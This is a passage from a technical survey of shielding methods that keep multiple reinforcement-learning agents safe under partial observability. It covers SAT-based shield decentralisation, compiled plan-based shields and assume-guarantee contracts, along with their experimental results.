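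Agents with either kind of shield committed no safety violations. Unshielded agents were also safe on two of the four grid maps when they started from fixed positions, so those two cases provide little evidence about the shields. Shielding made the clearest difference in the momentum environment when the agents saw their relative positions but not their speeds. In that setting, unshielded agents with random starting positions averaged 115.7 violations over 100 test episodes. The shields could infer the speeds from successive positions. Rewards were mostly similar with centralised and local shields, though on one map with random starting positions the averages were 88.4 and 80.3.

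Computing the centralised shield for the grid world took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The centralised shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states. The splitting algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the shield it receives, so computing that shield remains the harder task.

### What fails when the agents' possible-state sets differ

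In state (2,4) of the corridor, A thinks B may be in cell 4 or 5, and B thinks A may be in cell 1 or 2. The fixed-point algorithm still works because it uses only the model, and it correctly forbids only the joint action in which both agents enter cell 3. Problems arise when the agents try to apply this result.

A centralised post-shield needs the state and both agents' choices as input. If A and B each ran a copy, A's copy could not distinguish state (2,4) from (2,5). Even if it could, it would also need B's choice, because whether to replace A's move to the right depends on whether B is about to move left. Factored shields have the same problem at the borders between regions. A shield that covers cells 1 to 3 must receive B's choice when B tries to enter cell 3 from outside.

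If each agent instead uses a single-agent shield on its own possible-state set, the calculation fails when it predicts the next set because, like the single-agent belief update, it leaves out the other agent's action. A could allow for every move B might make, but those moves include B moving left until it runs into A, whatever A does. The algorithm would therefore mark all of A's possible-state sets as unsafe and permit no actions. A could assume that B obeys its own shield, but A would then have to know what that shield permits, which in turn depends on A's shield.

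Combining the two agents' shields as if they covered parts of one environment doesn't help either. In the compositional method, all the shields check the same agent's action, so the action is safe if none of them blocks it. A's move right and B's move left are different actions that are dangerous only in combination.

The 2022 decomposition fails when an agent looks up its permitted actions, because the agents no longer have a common label. Suppose the algorithm gives A the right of way in state (2,4), so A may enter cell 3 and B may not. In state (1,4), it lets both agents advance, since they would move to cells 2 and 3. B cannot tell these states apart. If B uses the permissions for (1,4) when the state is (2,4), the agents may collide.

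B could play safe by taking only actions that its shield permits in both states. It would then stay out of cell 3, as it does under the convention that gives the cell to A. But such an action does not always exist. In the same-or-opposite example, the algorithm might pick (a₀, a₀) for s₀, where the actions must match, and (a₀, a₁) for s₁, where they must differ. Agent 2, which cannot tell the states apart, would then have no action permitted in both, even though a safe pair of shields exists.

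## Splitting one shield among agents that see different things

In 2024, Melcer and colleagues published a method that chooses the agents' permitted actions for all states at once, which avoids the dead end in the same-or-opposite example. They present it as the first shielding method for Dec-POMDPs in general. The agents may observe different things and never communicate, and no agent has to observe everything that matters for safety.

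The agents could instead reason about each other's beliefs while they act, but this leads to the regress described earlier. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, points out that an agent even has to consider states it has ruled out. In state (2,4) of the corridor, for example, A must work out what it would do in (1,4), because B thinks (1,4) is possible. The 2024 method avoids the regress by fixing the permitted actions for each agent and observation in advance. While acting, an agent only has to look up its current observation.

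The method needs the same kind of model as a centralised shield, plus a list of the observations each agent might receive in each state. It first computes the centralised shield. If some starting state has no safe joint action, the method stops, because separate agents cannot do better than a controller that sees everything. Otherwise, it divides the centralised shield's permissions among the agents.

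### Dividing the safe joint actions of one state

Let C(s) be the set of joint actions that the centralised shield permits in state s. A split of s gives each agent i a non-empty set of actions dᵢ such that every combination is safe:

d₁ × … × dₙ ⊆ C(s)

A split is maximal if adding another action to any agent's set would make an unsafe combination possible. The method considers only maximal splits, because any other split can be enlarged into a maximal one without taking an action away from any agent.

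Melcer and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the junction. Agent 1 can take a₁ or a₂, agent 2 can take b₁ or b₂, and every joint action is safe except (a₂, b₂). There are two maximal splits:

- Agent 1 may take a₁ or a₂, and agent 2 must take b₁.
- Agent 1 must take a₁, and agent 2 may take b₁ or b₂.

Each split gives up one of the three safe joint actions, which can reduce the team's reward. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same pattern of safe actions and suppose that the team's reward is highest for the joint action labelled (a₂, b₁) here. Only the first split keeps this joint action. Permitting only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does would be worse than either split, since it would leave only (a₁, b₁).

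To find all the maximal splits of a state, the algorithm starts with a split that permits every action, then goes through the unsafe joint actions one at a time. If a split allows the unsafe joint action, the algorithm replaces that split with one smaller split for each agent, in which that agent loses its part of the joint action. It discards any split that leaves an agent with no actions or that is contained in another split. In the example, it starts with ({a₁, a₂}, {b₁, b₂}). Removing a₂ from agent 1 gives the second split above, and removing b₂ from agent 2 gives the first.

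The 2022 algorithm would find only one of the two, and which one depends on the order in which it tried to add actions. Listing them all takes little extra time, because the same list works for every state with the same safe joint actions.

### From states to observations

Suppose the designer has chosen one split for each state, and let dᵢ(s) be agent i's part of the split for s. The agent cannot see the state, so its shield permits an action only if the action is in dᵢ(s) for every state s that could have produced its observation o:

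Pᵢ(o) = ⋂ dᵢ(s), over all states s in which agent i might observe o

Any resulting combination of actions is safe, because each agent's permitted actions are among those that the split for the true state gives it, and that split contains only safe combinations. However, the product condition also requires every agent to always have a permitted action, and the intersection may be empty.

Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with a circle and a triangle on a three-by-three grid. Each agent sees only the squares next to it, including diagonally. Suppose that both must move at every step and may not leave the grid. If the circle is in the top left corner and sees nobody, the triangle may be in the top right corner, in which case both could move to the middle of the top row. Or it may be in the bottom left corner, in which case both could move to the middle of the left column. Each of these states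 has two maximal splits, which differ in who has right of way:

| Triangle's corner | Circle has right of way | Triangle has right of way |
|---|---|---|
| top right | circle: right or down; triangle: down | circle: down; triangle: left or down |
| bottom left | circle: right or down; triangle: right | circle: right; triangle: up or right |

If the triangle has right of way in both states, the circle may only move down in one state and only move right in the other. The circle cannot tell the states apart, so it has no move that is permitted in both. Any other combination of splits leaves it at least one such move.

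Giving the circle right of way everywhere would leave the triangle stuck in the same way. The agents are in neighbouring corners in eight states, and each of these states has two possible splits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose one split for each state. Only four of them leave both agents a move in every corner. In one of these four, an agent that is in a corner and sees nobody always moves clockwise.

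A naive algorithm picks an arbitrary maximal split for each state and reports failure if any intersection is empty. In this example, random choices would succeed with probability 1/64. Trying every combination would find a solution if one exists, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Choosing all the splits at once

Melcer and colleagues therefore leave the choice to a SAT solver. They describe the problem with two kinds of variables, each of which is either true or false:

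- choose(s, d) is true if d is the chosen split for state s.
- allow(i, o, a) is true if agent i may take action a after observation o.

The variables have to satisfy three families of constraints.

1. Every state gets one split. For each state s, exactly one of the variables choose(s, d) is true, where d ranges over the maximal splits of s.

2. Agents may not take actions that a chosen split leaves out. For each state s, each maximal split d of s, each agent i, each action a that is not in dᵢ, and each observation o that agent i might receive in s:

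   choose(s, d) ⇒ ¬allow(i, o, a)

3. Every agent always has a permitted action. For each agent i and each observation o:

   allow(i, o, a) is true for at least one action a

On the three-by-three grid, one constraint in the second family applies if the triangle in the top right corner has right of way. The circle then may not move right when it is in the top left corner and sees nobody. The third family requires that the circle have some permitted move after this observation. Without the first family, the solver could choose no splits and permit every action.

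If the solver finds a solution, the designer intersects the chosen splits, and none of the intersections can be empty. The result may still forbid more actions than necessary. For example, a split may forbid an action of agent 2 only because it would be dangerous combined with some action of agent 1. If agent 1 is then forbidden from taking that action because of a different state, agent 2's action may be safe. Melcer describes a final step that adds such actions until no more can be added safely.

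### Adding recent observations

When there is no solution or the shield is too restrictive, a designer can let the shields use earlier observations. Melcer and colleagues had to do this in the momentum environment from the 2022 experiments when the agents saw their relative position but not their speed. The agents must not collide or drift more than ten units apart, and whether they need to brake at a given distance depends on their speed. Neither the naive method nor the SAT method finds a shield that uses only the current position, but both succeed when one earlier observation is added.

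The extension treats an agent's current observation and the H before it as a single observation. For each state, the algorithm lists every sequence of H + 1 observations that an agent might have received by the time it arrives there. It starts with single observations and extends them along every possible transition. It also includes shorter sequences for the first few steps of an episode. The constraints keep the same form, with sequences in place of observations. While acting, each agent must store its last H observations.

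A shorter version of the paper, *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), describes a variant that also replaces each state with a sequence of recent states, so the choice of split can depend on what happened recently. For instance, the circle could have right of way if it arrived in its corner from one direction, and the triangle could have it if the circle arrived from the other.

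### Experiments with short-sighted agents

Melcer and colleagues tested the method in two new environments where the agents see different things. In each, two agents must reach their goals on a grid. The team gains 100 points once both have reached them, and loses 30 for a collision, 10 when an agent hits a wall, and 1 for any other step. Episodes last at most 500 steps.

The agents learned with neural networks that had memory, although the shields used only the current observation or the last few. If an agent chose a forbidden action, its shield replaced it with an arbitrary permitted one. Half of the time, the agent then learned from what actually happened. The other half, it learned as if the forbidden action had led to the same result with 10 fewer points, so that it would learn to avoid that action.

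The first environment, Nearby-Obs, uses four maps from earlier experiments. The agents see each other only if they are at most two moves apart. The 2022 decomposition cannot handle this, because the agents no longer observe the same things. But the problem is easy for the new methods, because agents that cannot see each other are at least three moves apart and cannot collide in the next step, so all their actions are safe. Both the naive and the SAT method found a shield without history in under a second.

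Nearby-Obs is therefore mainly a test of how well agents learn with such a shield. On one map with random starting positions, unshielded agents averaged 113 safety violations in 100 test episodes and a return (discounted sum of rewards) of 5.6. Shielded agents had no violations. Their average returns were 61.1 with the naive method, 45.0 with the SAT method and 61.8 with a centralised shield.

These averages come from 50 training runs each, with standard errors between 5 and 9 points. Melcer and colleagues see no reason why the naive method should produce better shields than the SAT method when both succeed. On another map, with fixed starting positions, the SAT method did better, averaging 48.5 against −2.4 for the naive method. So which safe shield a team happens to get may matter a good deal.

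On one of the other maps, all the teams with random starting positions averaged −49.0, with or without a shield. Using the discount factor of 0.98 from the shorter version of the paper, this is the score for losing a point at each of the 500 steps and never finishing the task. No team learned the task on this map, so its returns don't show whether shields help or hinder learning.

The second environment, Flashlight, is an empty square of 6 by 6 or 10 by 10 cells. The agents see only the cells directly next to them, and they must move at every step because standing still counts as a safety violation. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other agent for one step if that agent is within five cells. The flashlight then needs several steps to recharge, and attempts to use it before then fail.

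Here the agents often cannot tell apart states that require different actions. When an agent sees nobody, the other agent may be two cells away in any direction, and the first agent cannot simply wait. The 2022 decomposition does not apply. The naive method fails even with one earlier observation, while the SAT method succeeds without any.

Agents that cannot see each other can keep moving forever without colliding. For example, two agents can follow a one-way loop that visits each cell of the square once, with both moving to the next cell at every step. If they start in different cells, they will always be in different cells. A shield that permitted only these moves would be safe without any flashlight, but it would leave the agents no choice of move.

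A shield can permit more moves when agents have more information. Tripakis and Amato (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, describe what happens when the flashlight goes out. At first, the other agent can have moved only a little, so a shield that remembers the last observation can still permit many moves. A step later, the other agent could be in many more places, so the shield has to be more restrictive.

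The table shows the average returns on the small square with random starting positions. The last column also gives the average number of violations in 100 test episodes. The shielded agents had no violations.

| Recharge time | No history | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Centralised shield | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
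| 4 steps | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 steps | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

History hardly matters beyond the first step when the flashlight recharges quickly, but it matters a great deal when recharging takes six steps. With a slow flashlight, each agent spends most of its time not knowing where the other is, so it has to follow the shield's most restrictive rules more often. The rules themselves are the same for any recharge time, because the shield's model leaves out the battery, and in it any attempt to use the flashlight may fail.

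Each average comes from only ten training runs, and some are very uncertain. For a recharge time of six steps, the standard errors are 15.8 points without history, 12.7 with one earlier observation, and 1.7 with two. The overall pattern is still clear enough, since more history helped at every recharge time above three.

Unshielded agents did about as well as agents with a centralised shield, and better than agents with local shields. The unshielded agents had only five to seven violations in 100 test episodes, but committed hundreds of thousands during training. Whether the shield is worth the lost reward depends on how bad an accident is.

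The local shields sometimes did better than the centralised one on the large square, even though a centralised shield forbids less. With random starting positions and a recharge time of two steps, agents whose shields used one earlier observation averaged 57.2, compared with 16.9 for a centralised shield and 43.2 for no shield. To explain similar results elsewhere, Melcer and colleagues suggest that a centralised shield can make the environment seem erratic and harder to learn, because it may permit an action at one moment and forbid it at the next based on something the agent cannot see. A local shield always gives the same permissions after the same observations.

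The advantage disappeared as the flashlight took longer to recharge. With a recharge time of four steps, the local shields with one earlier observation averaged −55.1, compared with 38.9 for the centralised shield. Local shields without history averaged −171.7, far worse than wandering for 500 steps. Since the shields prevented the agents from colliding or standing still, the agents were presumably running into walls, which loses points but is not a safety violation.

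The computation needed to split the shield grows quickly as histories get longer. The next table gives the number of SAT variables and the time a laptop took to split the centralised shield. The times do not include computing the centralised shield, which often takes much longer.

| Square | Earlier observations | SAT variables | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0 | 15,106 | under 0.1 |
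| 6 × 6 | 1 | 602,990 | 3.0 |
| 6 × 6 | 2 | 25,841,806 | 273 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 127,296 | 0.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 5,763,840 | 52.9 |

Each additional observation on the small square multiplies the number of variables by about 40. At that rate, a third observation would require about a billion variables. The solver still runs far faster than in the worst case, where the running time doubles with every added variable. Melcer and colleagues think this is partly because many of the constraints involve only one or two variables, so setting one variable often immediately determines the values of others.

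### What a failed search means

If the solver finds a solution, the resulting shield is safe in the model. If it proves that there is no solution, a safe shield that reads the same number of observations may still exist.

A shield only has to work in states that the agents can reach while obeying it, and Melcer and colleagues define the problem this way. Their constraints are stricter, because they also cover states that the finished shield would never let the agents enter. Suppose that two robots are outside a room in which they would face the two-bit problem, and that they can stay outside forever. A controller that saw both bits could always choose a safe joint action in the room, so the centralised shield lets the robots enter. No pair of local shields can always choose a safe joint action there. The constraints for the room therefore contradict each other, and the solver finds no solution,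 even though shields that always keep the robots outside would be safe.

The environment with momentum seems to be a real case of this. The agents start with no relative speed, so if both always push in the same direction, the distance between them never changes and they never collide. This rule requires no history. But the SAT method fails without history because its constraints also cover states in which the agents are already moving fast relative to each other, and those states never arise under the rule.

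Taken literally, the constraints would rule out a shield even for the tram crossing. If both trams are one step from the crossing and cannot stop, no joint action is safe, so there is no split to choose. The text accompanying the formulas mentions only reachable states, so the program presumably leaves out states like this one, which the centralised shield already prevents. Leaving out unreachable states would not help the two robots, because the centralised shield lets them into the room.

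Chatterjee and colleagues' SAT method for single agents does not have this gap. It includes a variable for each state that must be true if the agent can reach the state under the chosen policy, and it imposes the other requirements only on those states. If it finds no solution when it allows for long enough paths to the target, then no policy that depends only on the current observation meets the requirements.

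The same idea would work for several agents. The designer could add a variable reach(s) for each state, make it true for every starting state and false for every bad state, and require that

reach(s) ∧ allow(1, o₁, a₁) ∧ … ∧ allow(n, oₙ, aₙ) ⇒ reach(s′)

whenever the agents might observe o₁ to oₙ in s, and joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) can lead from s to s′. An agent would need a permitted action only after observations that it might receive in a reachable state. These constraints could replace the splits altogether, and they have a solution exactly when a safe shield exists that reads only the current observation. The disadvantage is that there is a constraint for every combination of observations and actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

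An algorithm can always determine whether a safe shield with a fixed amount of memory exists. The undecidability of the general problem, to which Melcer and colleagues attribute failures, therefore matters only when a search has failed and the designer has to decide whether to try a longer history. A longer history is also only one kind of memory. If neither agent's observation ever changes, they cannot work out from their last few observations whether the current step is odd or even, so they cannot take turns for long.

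The shorter version of the paper defines the problem more strictly, requiring the shield to give safe permissions in every state of the model. For that problem, the solver's answer is conclusive either way. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis later describe the method in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as working on a "best-effort basis", which is a fair description for the original problem.

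### Safe agents that cannot do their task

A successful search can still produce a shield that makes the task impossible. None of the three families of constraints covers the agents' goals, so the solver accepts any shield that is safe and always leaves each agent at least one action.

The safe rules described above for the momentum and Flashlight environments are both useless in this way. Agents that always push in the same direction never move relative to each other, although their task is to reach a particular relative position. Agents that follow the same loop through a square always stay the same number of cells apart along the loop, so if they have to be on their goals at the same time, they can succeed only if they start the right distance apart. In experiments by Yang and Yoshida, one very cautious shield prevented all collisions between two randomly moving agents, but the agents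 reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

Choosing the shield that permits the most actions does not always help. Adalat and colleagues point out that a shield can permit many actions of little value while excluding the coordinated behaviour with the highest reward. In the example with three safe joint actions, both maximal splits permit two of them. But if the team needs (a₂, b₁), only the split that requires agent 2 to take b₁ permits it.

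Shields from the 2024 method are not required to keep agents out of dead ends, unlike some of the single-agent shields described earlier. Melcer and colleagues suggest developing measures of how useful a shield is, or adjusting the shield during training in response to what the agents learn, while keeping it safe throughout.

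## Using memory and advance commitments to permit more safe actions

A local shield often forbids harmless actions because its agent cannot tell what the others are doing. A designer can reduce this uncertainty without letting the agents communicate. The shield can store more than the last few observations, for instance how far the team has got in an agreed plan. Alternatively, the other agents can commit in advance not to take certain actions, so the shield no longer has to guard against them.

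### Agents that see nothing

Adding earlier observations, as Melcer and colleagues do, does not help an agent that always observes the same thing. Yang and Yoshida give an example with two such agents on a three-by-three grid. Agent 1 starts at the top of the middle column, with its target at the bottom. Agent 2 starts at the left end of the middle row, with its target at the right end. Their paths cross in the middle cell.

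A shield that uses only the current observation has to permit the same actions at every step. It can still be safe, for example if agent 2 must always stay and agent 1 may only move up, down or stay, but only agent 1 can then reach its target. For both agents to reach their targets, the shields would have to permit agent 1 to move down and agent 2 to move right at every step, including the first, when both moves lead to the middle cell. Yang and Yoshida write that no shield can depend solely on local observations here, which is true only if both agents have to reach their targets.

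The agents can both succeed if they follow a timetable:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves down to the middle cell | stays |
| 2 | moves down to its target | moves right to the middle cell |
| 3 | stays | moves right to its target |

In Yang and Yoshida's method, the designer writes such a plan as a process, a short formula that describes which states the team may pass through. The process for this example is

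(S₁ . S₂ . S₃ . idle) ‖g fail

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of states permitted after the first, second and third steps. Here each contains a single state. "Idle" marks a successful end and "fail" an unsuccessful one. The symbol ‖g means that the team follows the left-hand process if the current state is in the set g, and the right-hand process otherwise. Here g contains only the starting state. A process can also repeat. For example, μX . S . X requires every future state to be in S.

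A compiler turns the process into shields in three stages:

1. It builds an automaton that keeps track of how much of the process remains.
2. It builds a global state machine that reads the true state at each step and gives each agent a set of permitted actions. To find these sets, the compiler collects the joint actions that can take the team from any of the states it might be in to the next permitted set. It then picks a largest product of individual action sets that contains only such joint actions.
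3. It builds a local state machine for each agent, which reads only that agent's observations. The local machine keeps a list of the global machine's states that fit these observations, and permits an action only if the global machine would permit it in all of them.

In the example, agent 1's local machine permits only "down" in the first two steps and only "stay" afterwards. Agent 2's machine permits "stay", then "right" twice, then "stay". Since the agents see nothing, their machines only count steps. The global machine has six states, so a local machine could need up to 2⁶ = 64 states, one for each combination of global states, but these two need only five each.

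The two agents learn nothing about each other while they act. They are safe because they start at the same time from a known state and follow matching timetables. The designer also had to solve the hard part, deciding who should cross first.

### When a step goes wrong

If the team has left the plan, the global machine is in its "fail" state and provides no safe actions. A local machine may be unable to rule this out. Yang and Yoshida treat a failed branch as permitting every action, so that it does not restrict the agent. The local machine reports a shield failure only if every branch on its list has failed.

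The agents that see nothing need this rule because, from the second step onwards, their machines list a failed branch beside the normal one. If the failed branch permitted no actions, neither agent would have any permitted actions.

The rule is dangerous only if failure can actually happen. Suppose agent 1's first move fails, leaving it at the top, and neither agent notices. In the second step, Yang and Yoshida's local machines still permit only "down" for agent 1 and only "right" for agent 2, so both agents enter the middle cell. The global machine would have detected the problem, but it needs the true state, which neither agent knows.

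The danger is considerable even if slips are rare. If each attempted move fails with probability 0.1, the probability that exactly one of agent 1's two moves fails is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In that case, agent 1 ends up in the middle cell and stays there. Agent 2 enters that cell by the third step with probability 0.99, so the agents collide in about 18% of runs.

The second stage of the compiler has a related weakness. It accepts a joint action if it can lead to the next permitted set, whereas a centralised shield accepts one only if all its possible outcomes are safe. The two tests agree when moves always succeed, but not when moves may slip.

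Yang and Yoshida therefore check each compiled shield with PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in models of this kind, rather than rely on a general proof that compiled shields are safe. PRISM finds the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure over all the ways the agents might choose among their permitted actions. All four numbers are 0 in the example without slips. If the designer included slips in the model, the check would reveal the risk, but the designer would then have to write a better process.

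### Path-finding with two and three agents

Yang and Yoshida also tested two repeating processes on random grids with obstacles. Each agent has to reach its target without entering the same cell as another agent. It sees the cells within a given radius and the rough direction of its target.

The cautious process requires only that every state be free of collisions, so the compiler looks for joint actions that are safe in all collision-free states. Because almost any move would cause a collision in one of these states, the agents often have to stay where they are. The permissive process has a separate branch for each joint observation, which lets it permit a move in one situation and forbid it in another.

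The table shows the results when the agents chose at random among their permitted actions. The four-by-four grids had nine obstacles, leaving only seven free cells, and the three-by-three grid had three obstacles. Neither shield allowed any collisions.

| Grid | Agents | Radius | Collided, no shield | Reached targets, no shield | Reached targets, cautious shield | Reached targets, permissive shield | Ran out of actions, permissive shield |
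|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 2 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 1 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 0 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 2 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 1 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 29.2% | 36.3% |

With two agents that can see at least one cell away, the permissive shield is clearly better than either alternative. Even agents that move at random usually reach their targets, because they never crash on the way. But these results show little about the value of memory, because both processes return to their starting point after every step and the local machines have hardly anything to store. The permissive shield does better because it distinguishes observations more finely.

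With three agents and a radius of 1 on the larger grid, the permissive shield runs out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs, even though all agents can safely stay put at any time and the cautious shield never runs out. This happens because the compiler picks a largest product for each joint observation separately, much as the naive method picks an arbitrary split for each state. A largest product might let agent 1 move into agent 2's cell, and agent 2 is then not allowed to stay there. If agent 2 cannot tell this situation from one where it is only allowed to stay, it has no permitted action. Yang and Yoshida suggest choosing the products with the SAT method of Melcer and colleagues instead, which would avoid some of these failures.

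Yang and Yoshida count a shield failure as a separate outcome and do not specify what the agents should do next. The absence of collisions therefore applies only to the time before a failure. Telling an agent to stop when its shield fails would not always be safe, because another agent's shield may still permit a move into the stopped agent's cell. All the agents would have to stop in the same step, but the others may not know that a shield has failed. The product condition requires every agent to always have a permitted action, so the permissive shield is not a safe shield on the grids where it fails.

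Yang and Yoshida trained two learning agents on a three-by-three grid, where no failures occurred. Adding the permissive shield to agents that had learned without a shield worked about as well as training them with it. With the cautious shield, even trained agents did only slightly better than random ones.

### Promises made in advance

The timetable works because each agent has in effect promised to be in certain cells at certain times. Multi-agent systems used such commitments before shields existed. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied robots on an n-by-n grid that cannot sense one another and receive new destinations at random times. Their first traffic law makes every robot move constantly along a one-way loop through all the cells, like the loop that prevents collisions in the Flashlight environment. Each robot reaches any destination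 within about n² steps, but on a ten-by-ten grid it may need 99 steps to reach a cell next to it.

Robots that can see the neighbouring cells can follow a less rigid law. Shoham and Tennenholtz's second law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with rules for which robot goes first at junctions. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes at most roughly t + 2n. The law also dictates how a robot moves and waits inside each block between the streets, but a robot with several destinations can still plan the order in which it visits them.

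Shoham and Tennenholtz explain that a stricter law makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer actions. They also prove that finding a law under which every agent can still achieve its goals is NP-complete in general.

The same trade-off appears in the example from Adalat and colleagues, where each agent chooses 0 or 1 and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. Shields that guard against everything the other agent might do permit only (0,0). If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose either action, which adds (1,0), the joint action with the highest reward. The promise doesn't restrict agent 2 any further, because its shield already prevented it from choosing 1.

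In a single state, such a promise has the same effect as a maximal split, which also decides which agent gives way. In the corridor, for example, the convention that gives cell 3 to A is a promise by B to stay out of it. Promises are more useful when the danger is several steps ahead, because they let an agent start something that is safe only if the others act in a certain way later.

### Promises in a fixed order

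*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) shows how to use promises to compute shields with assume-guarantee reasoning. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of proving facts about a large system by proving that each part behaves correctly if certain other parts do.

One example in the paper is a line of cars numbered from back to front. Each car except the one at the front has its own agent, which chooses every second whether to brake, coast or accelerate. The agent observes its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. All gaps must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

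The rearmost car, car 1, can have a shield that controls the gap to the car ahead, but car 2 can't, even though giving every car such a shield seems natural. If car 1 crashes into car 2 from behind, both cars come to a standstill, and car 2 can no longer control its distance from car 3. Seeing car 1 would not help car 2, because car 2 cannot prevent the crash.

The solution is for car 1 to promise never to hit car 2. Car 1 can keep this promise without relying on any other agent. Car 2 relies on it and promises never to hit car 3, and so on up the line. In general, each agent's shield may rely only on the promises of agents earlier in the order. To compute the shield for agent i, the designer proceeds as follows:

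1. Start with the model of the whole system and remove everything that would break the promises of agents 1 to i − 1.
2. Reduce the model to the variables that agent i observes. If several states look the same to agent i, anything that can happen in one of them counts as possible.
3. Compute an ordinary single-agent shield for agent i's promise in this smaller model. An observation counts as bad if any state that fits it would break the promise.

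The third step has to be this strict. If an observation counted as acceptable when even one state consistent with it was acceptable, two agents could each make a move that is harmless alone but together reach a bad state, like the robots at the junction.

The proof that the finished shields are safe takes the agents in order. Agent 1 keeps its promise whatever the others do. Agent 2's shield works as long as agent 1 does nothing that the first step removed from the model, which agent 1's shield ensures. The same argument applies to each later agent. If the promises together imply the safety requirement, and every agent still has a permitted action, the team is safe.

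This approach saves a lot of computation. For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a centralised shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the local shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, a single local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents in a line of ten cars could use a copy of it.

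The promises also make learning easier. Since no car hits the one ahead, a car is unaffected by anything behind it, so the agents can learn one at a time from front to back. The agents aimed to keep the gaps small. The total of all their gaps over 100 seconds averaged 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded agents that acted at random. The best team without shields achieved 16,854 by driving very close together and accepting some crashes.

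A second example is a chemical plant with ten connected tanks. Each agent sees only the level of its own tank and a shared clock, and opens or closes three inflows. No tank may overflow, and tanks 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, may not run empty. Tank 9's agent cannot guarantee this alone, because the tank's outside supplier cannot meet the highest demand. Every agent therefore commits to never letting its own tank run empty. This is stricter than the original requirement, but it makes local shields possible, and they took less than a second to compute. Agents that learned in sequence with these shields had a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a central controller with the same shields and 291 for the best unshielded team.

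The designer has to supply both the promises and their order. Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable promises "an art" and leave automating it to future work. The order also rules out promises that depend on each other. If two robots carrying a tray can each keep it level only if the other does, neither can promise first.

### Mutual promises

Designers can easily make mistakes when promises depend on each other. Suppose each robot promises that the tray will stay level, and a designer checks each robot by assuming that the other keeps its promise. This assumes that the tray stays level, so both checks succeed even if both robots let go. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives an abstract version of this counterexample.

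The usual remedy is to argue step by step through time. Each agent may assume only that the others have kept their promises so far, and must keep its own in the next step. If no promise is broken at the start, no agent can be the first to break one. However, Maier proves that a method that checks the parts only one at a time and never approves an unsafe system must reject some correct systems.

Adalat and colleagues avoid this limit by checking all the promises together. They call a set of promises, one for each agent, a contract. Each promise is a formula such as "always stay off the other agent's route". Their method first checks that the promises together imply the team's safety requirement. It then adds a monitor for each promise to the model of the environment, which is a small state machine that enters a bad state as soon as the promise is broken.

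Let x be a combined state, made up of the state of the environment and the states of all the monitors. The method starts with all combined states and repeatedly removes those from which the agents cannot be sure of keeping their promises:

Wₖ₊₁ = {x : no promise is broken in x, and some product R = R¹ × … × Rⁿ satisfies Post(x, a) ⊆ Wₖ for every a in R}

Here each Rⁱ is a non-empty set of actions for agent i. If the starting state remains in the final set W, the contract is certified, and agent i's shield permits the actions in Rⁱ. Every combination of permitted actions leads back into W, so no promise is ever broken.

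This is closely related to the algorithm for a centralised shield. A single joint action is also a product, with one action for each agent, so a combined state survives if and only if a central controller could keep all the promises from there. Requiring a product makes no further states unsafe, but it limits which joint actions the shields can permit. In the example with (1,1), where two products are equally large, a promise by agent 2 to choose 0 makes the method pick the one that contains (1,0).

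However, the calculation covers the full state of the environment and all the monitors, so it loses the main computational advantage of Brorholt and colleagues' approach, which is working with a few variables at a time.

### Choosing among contracts

Adalat and colleagues search through many short formulas, keep the contracts that pass the check, and let the agents try them during training, so a designer does not have to know in advance which contract is best. After each block of episodes, a selection rule chooses a contract based on the team's recent rewards, with a bonus for contracts the team has rarely tried. The agents are safe throughout because every contract is certified and they switch only between episodes. If some certified contract permits the best safe policy, the team can achieve the best safe reward, although there is no proof that the selection rule will find that contract.

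In one of the six test environments, two agents, the holders, keep doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. If the holders might leave at any moment, the shield has to keep the runner away from the doors, so the runner never reaches the goal. If the holders commit to staying on their plates until the runner has arrived, the shield can let the runner through.

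In this environment and two others, a warehouse and a routing puzzle, no set of shields that guard against every action by teammates could enforce the full safety rule and still let the team start. Such shields existed in the remaining three environments, but teams with contract shields earned higher rewards there, close to those of a shielded team under central control. Each result comes from three training runs.

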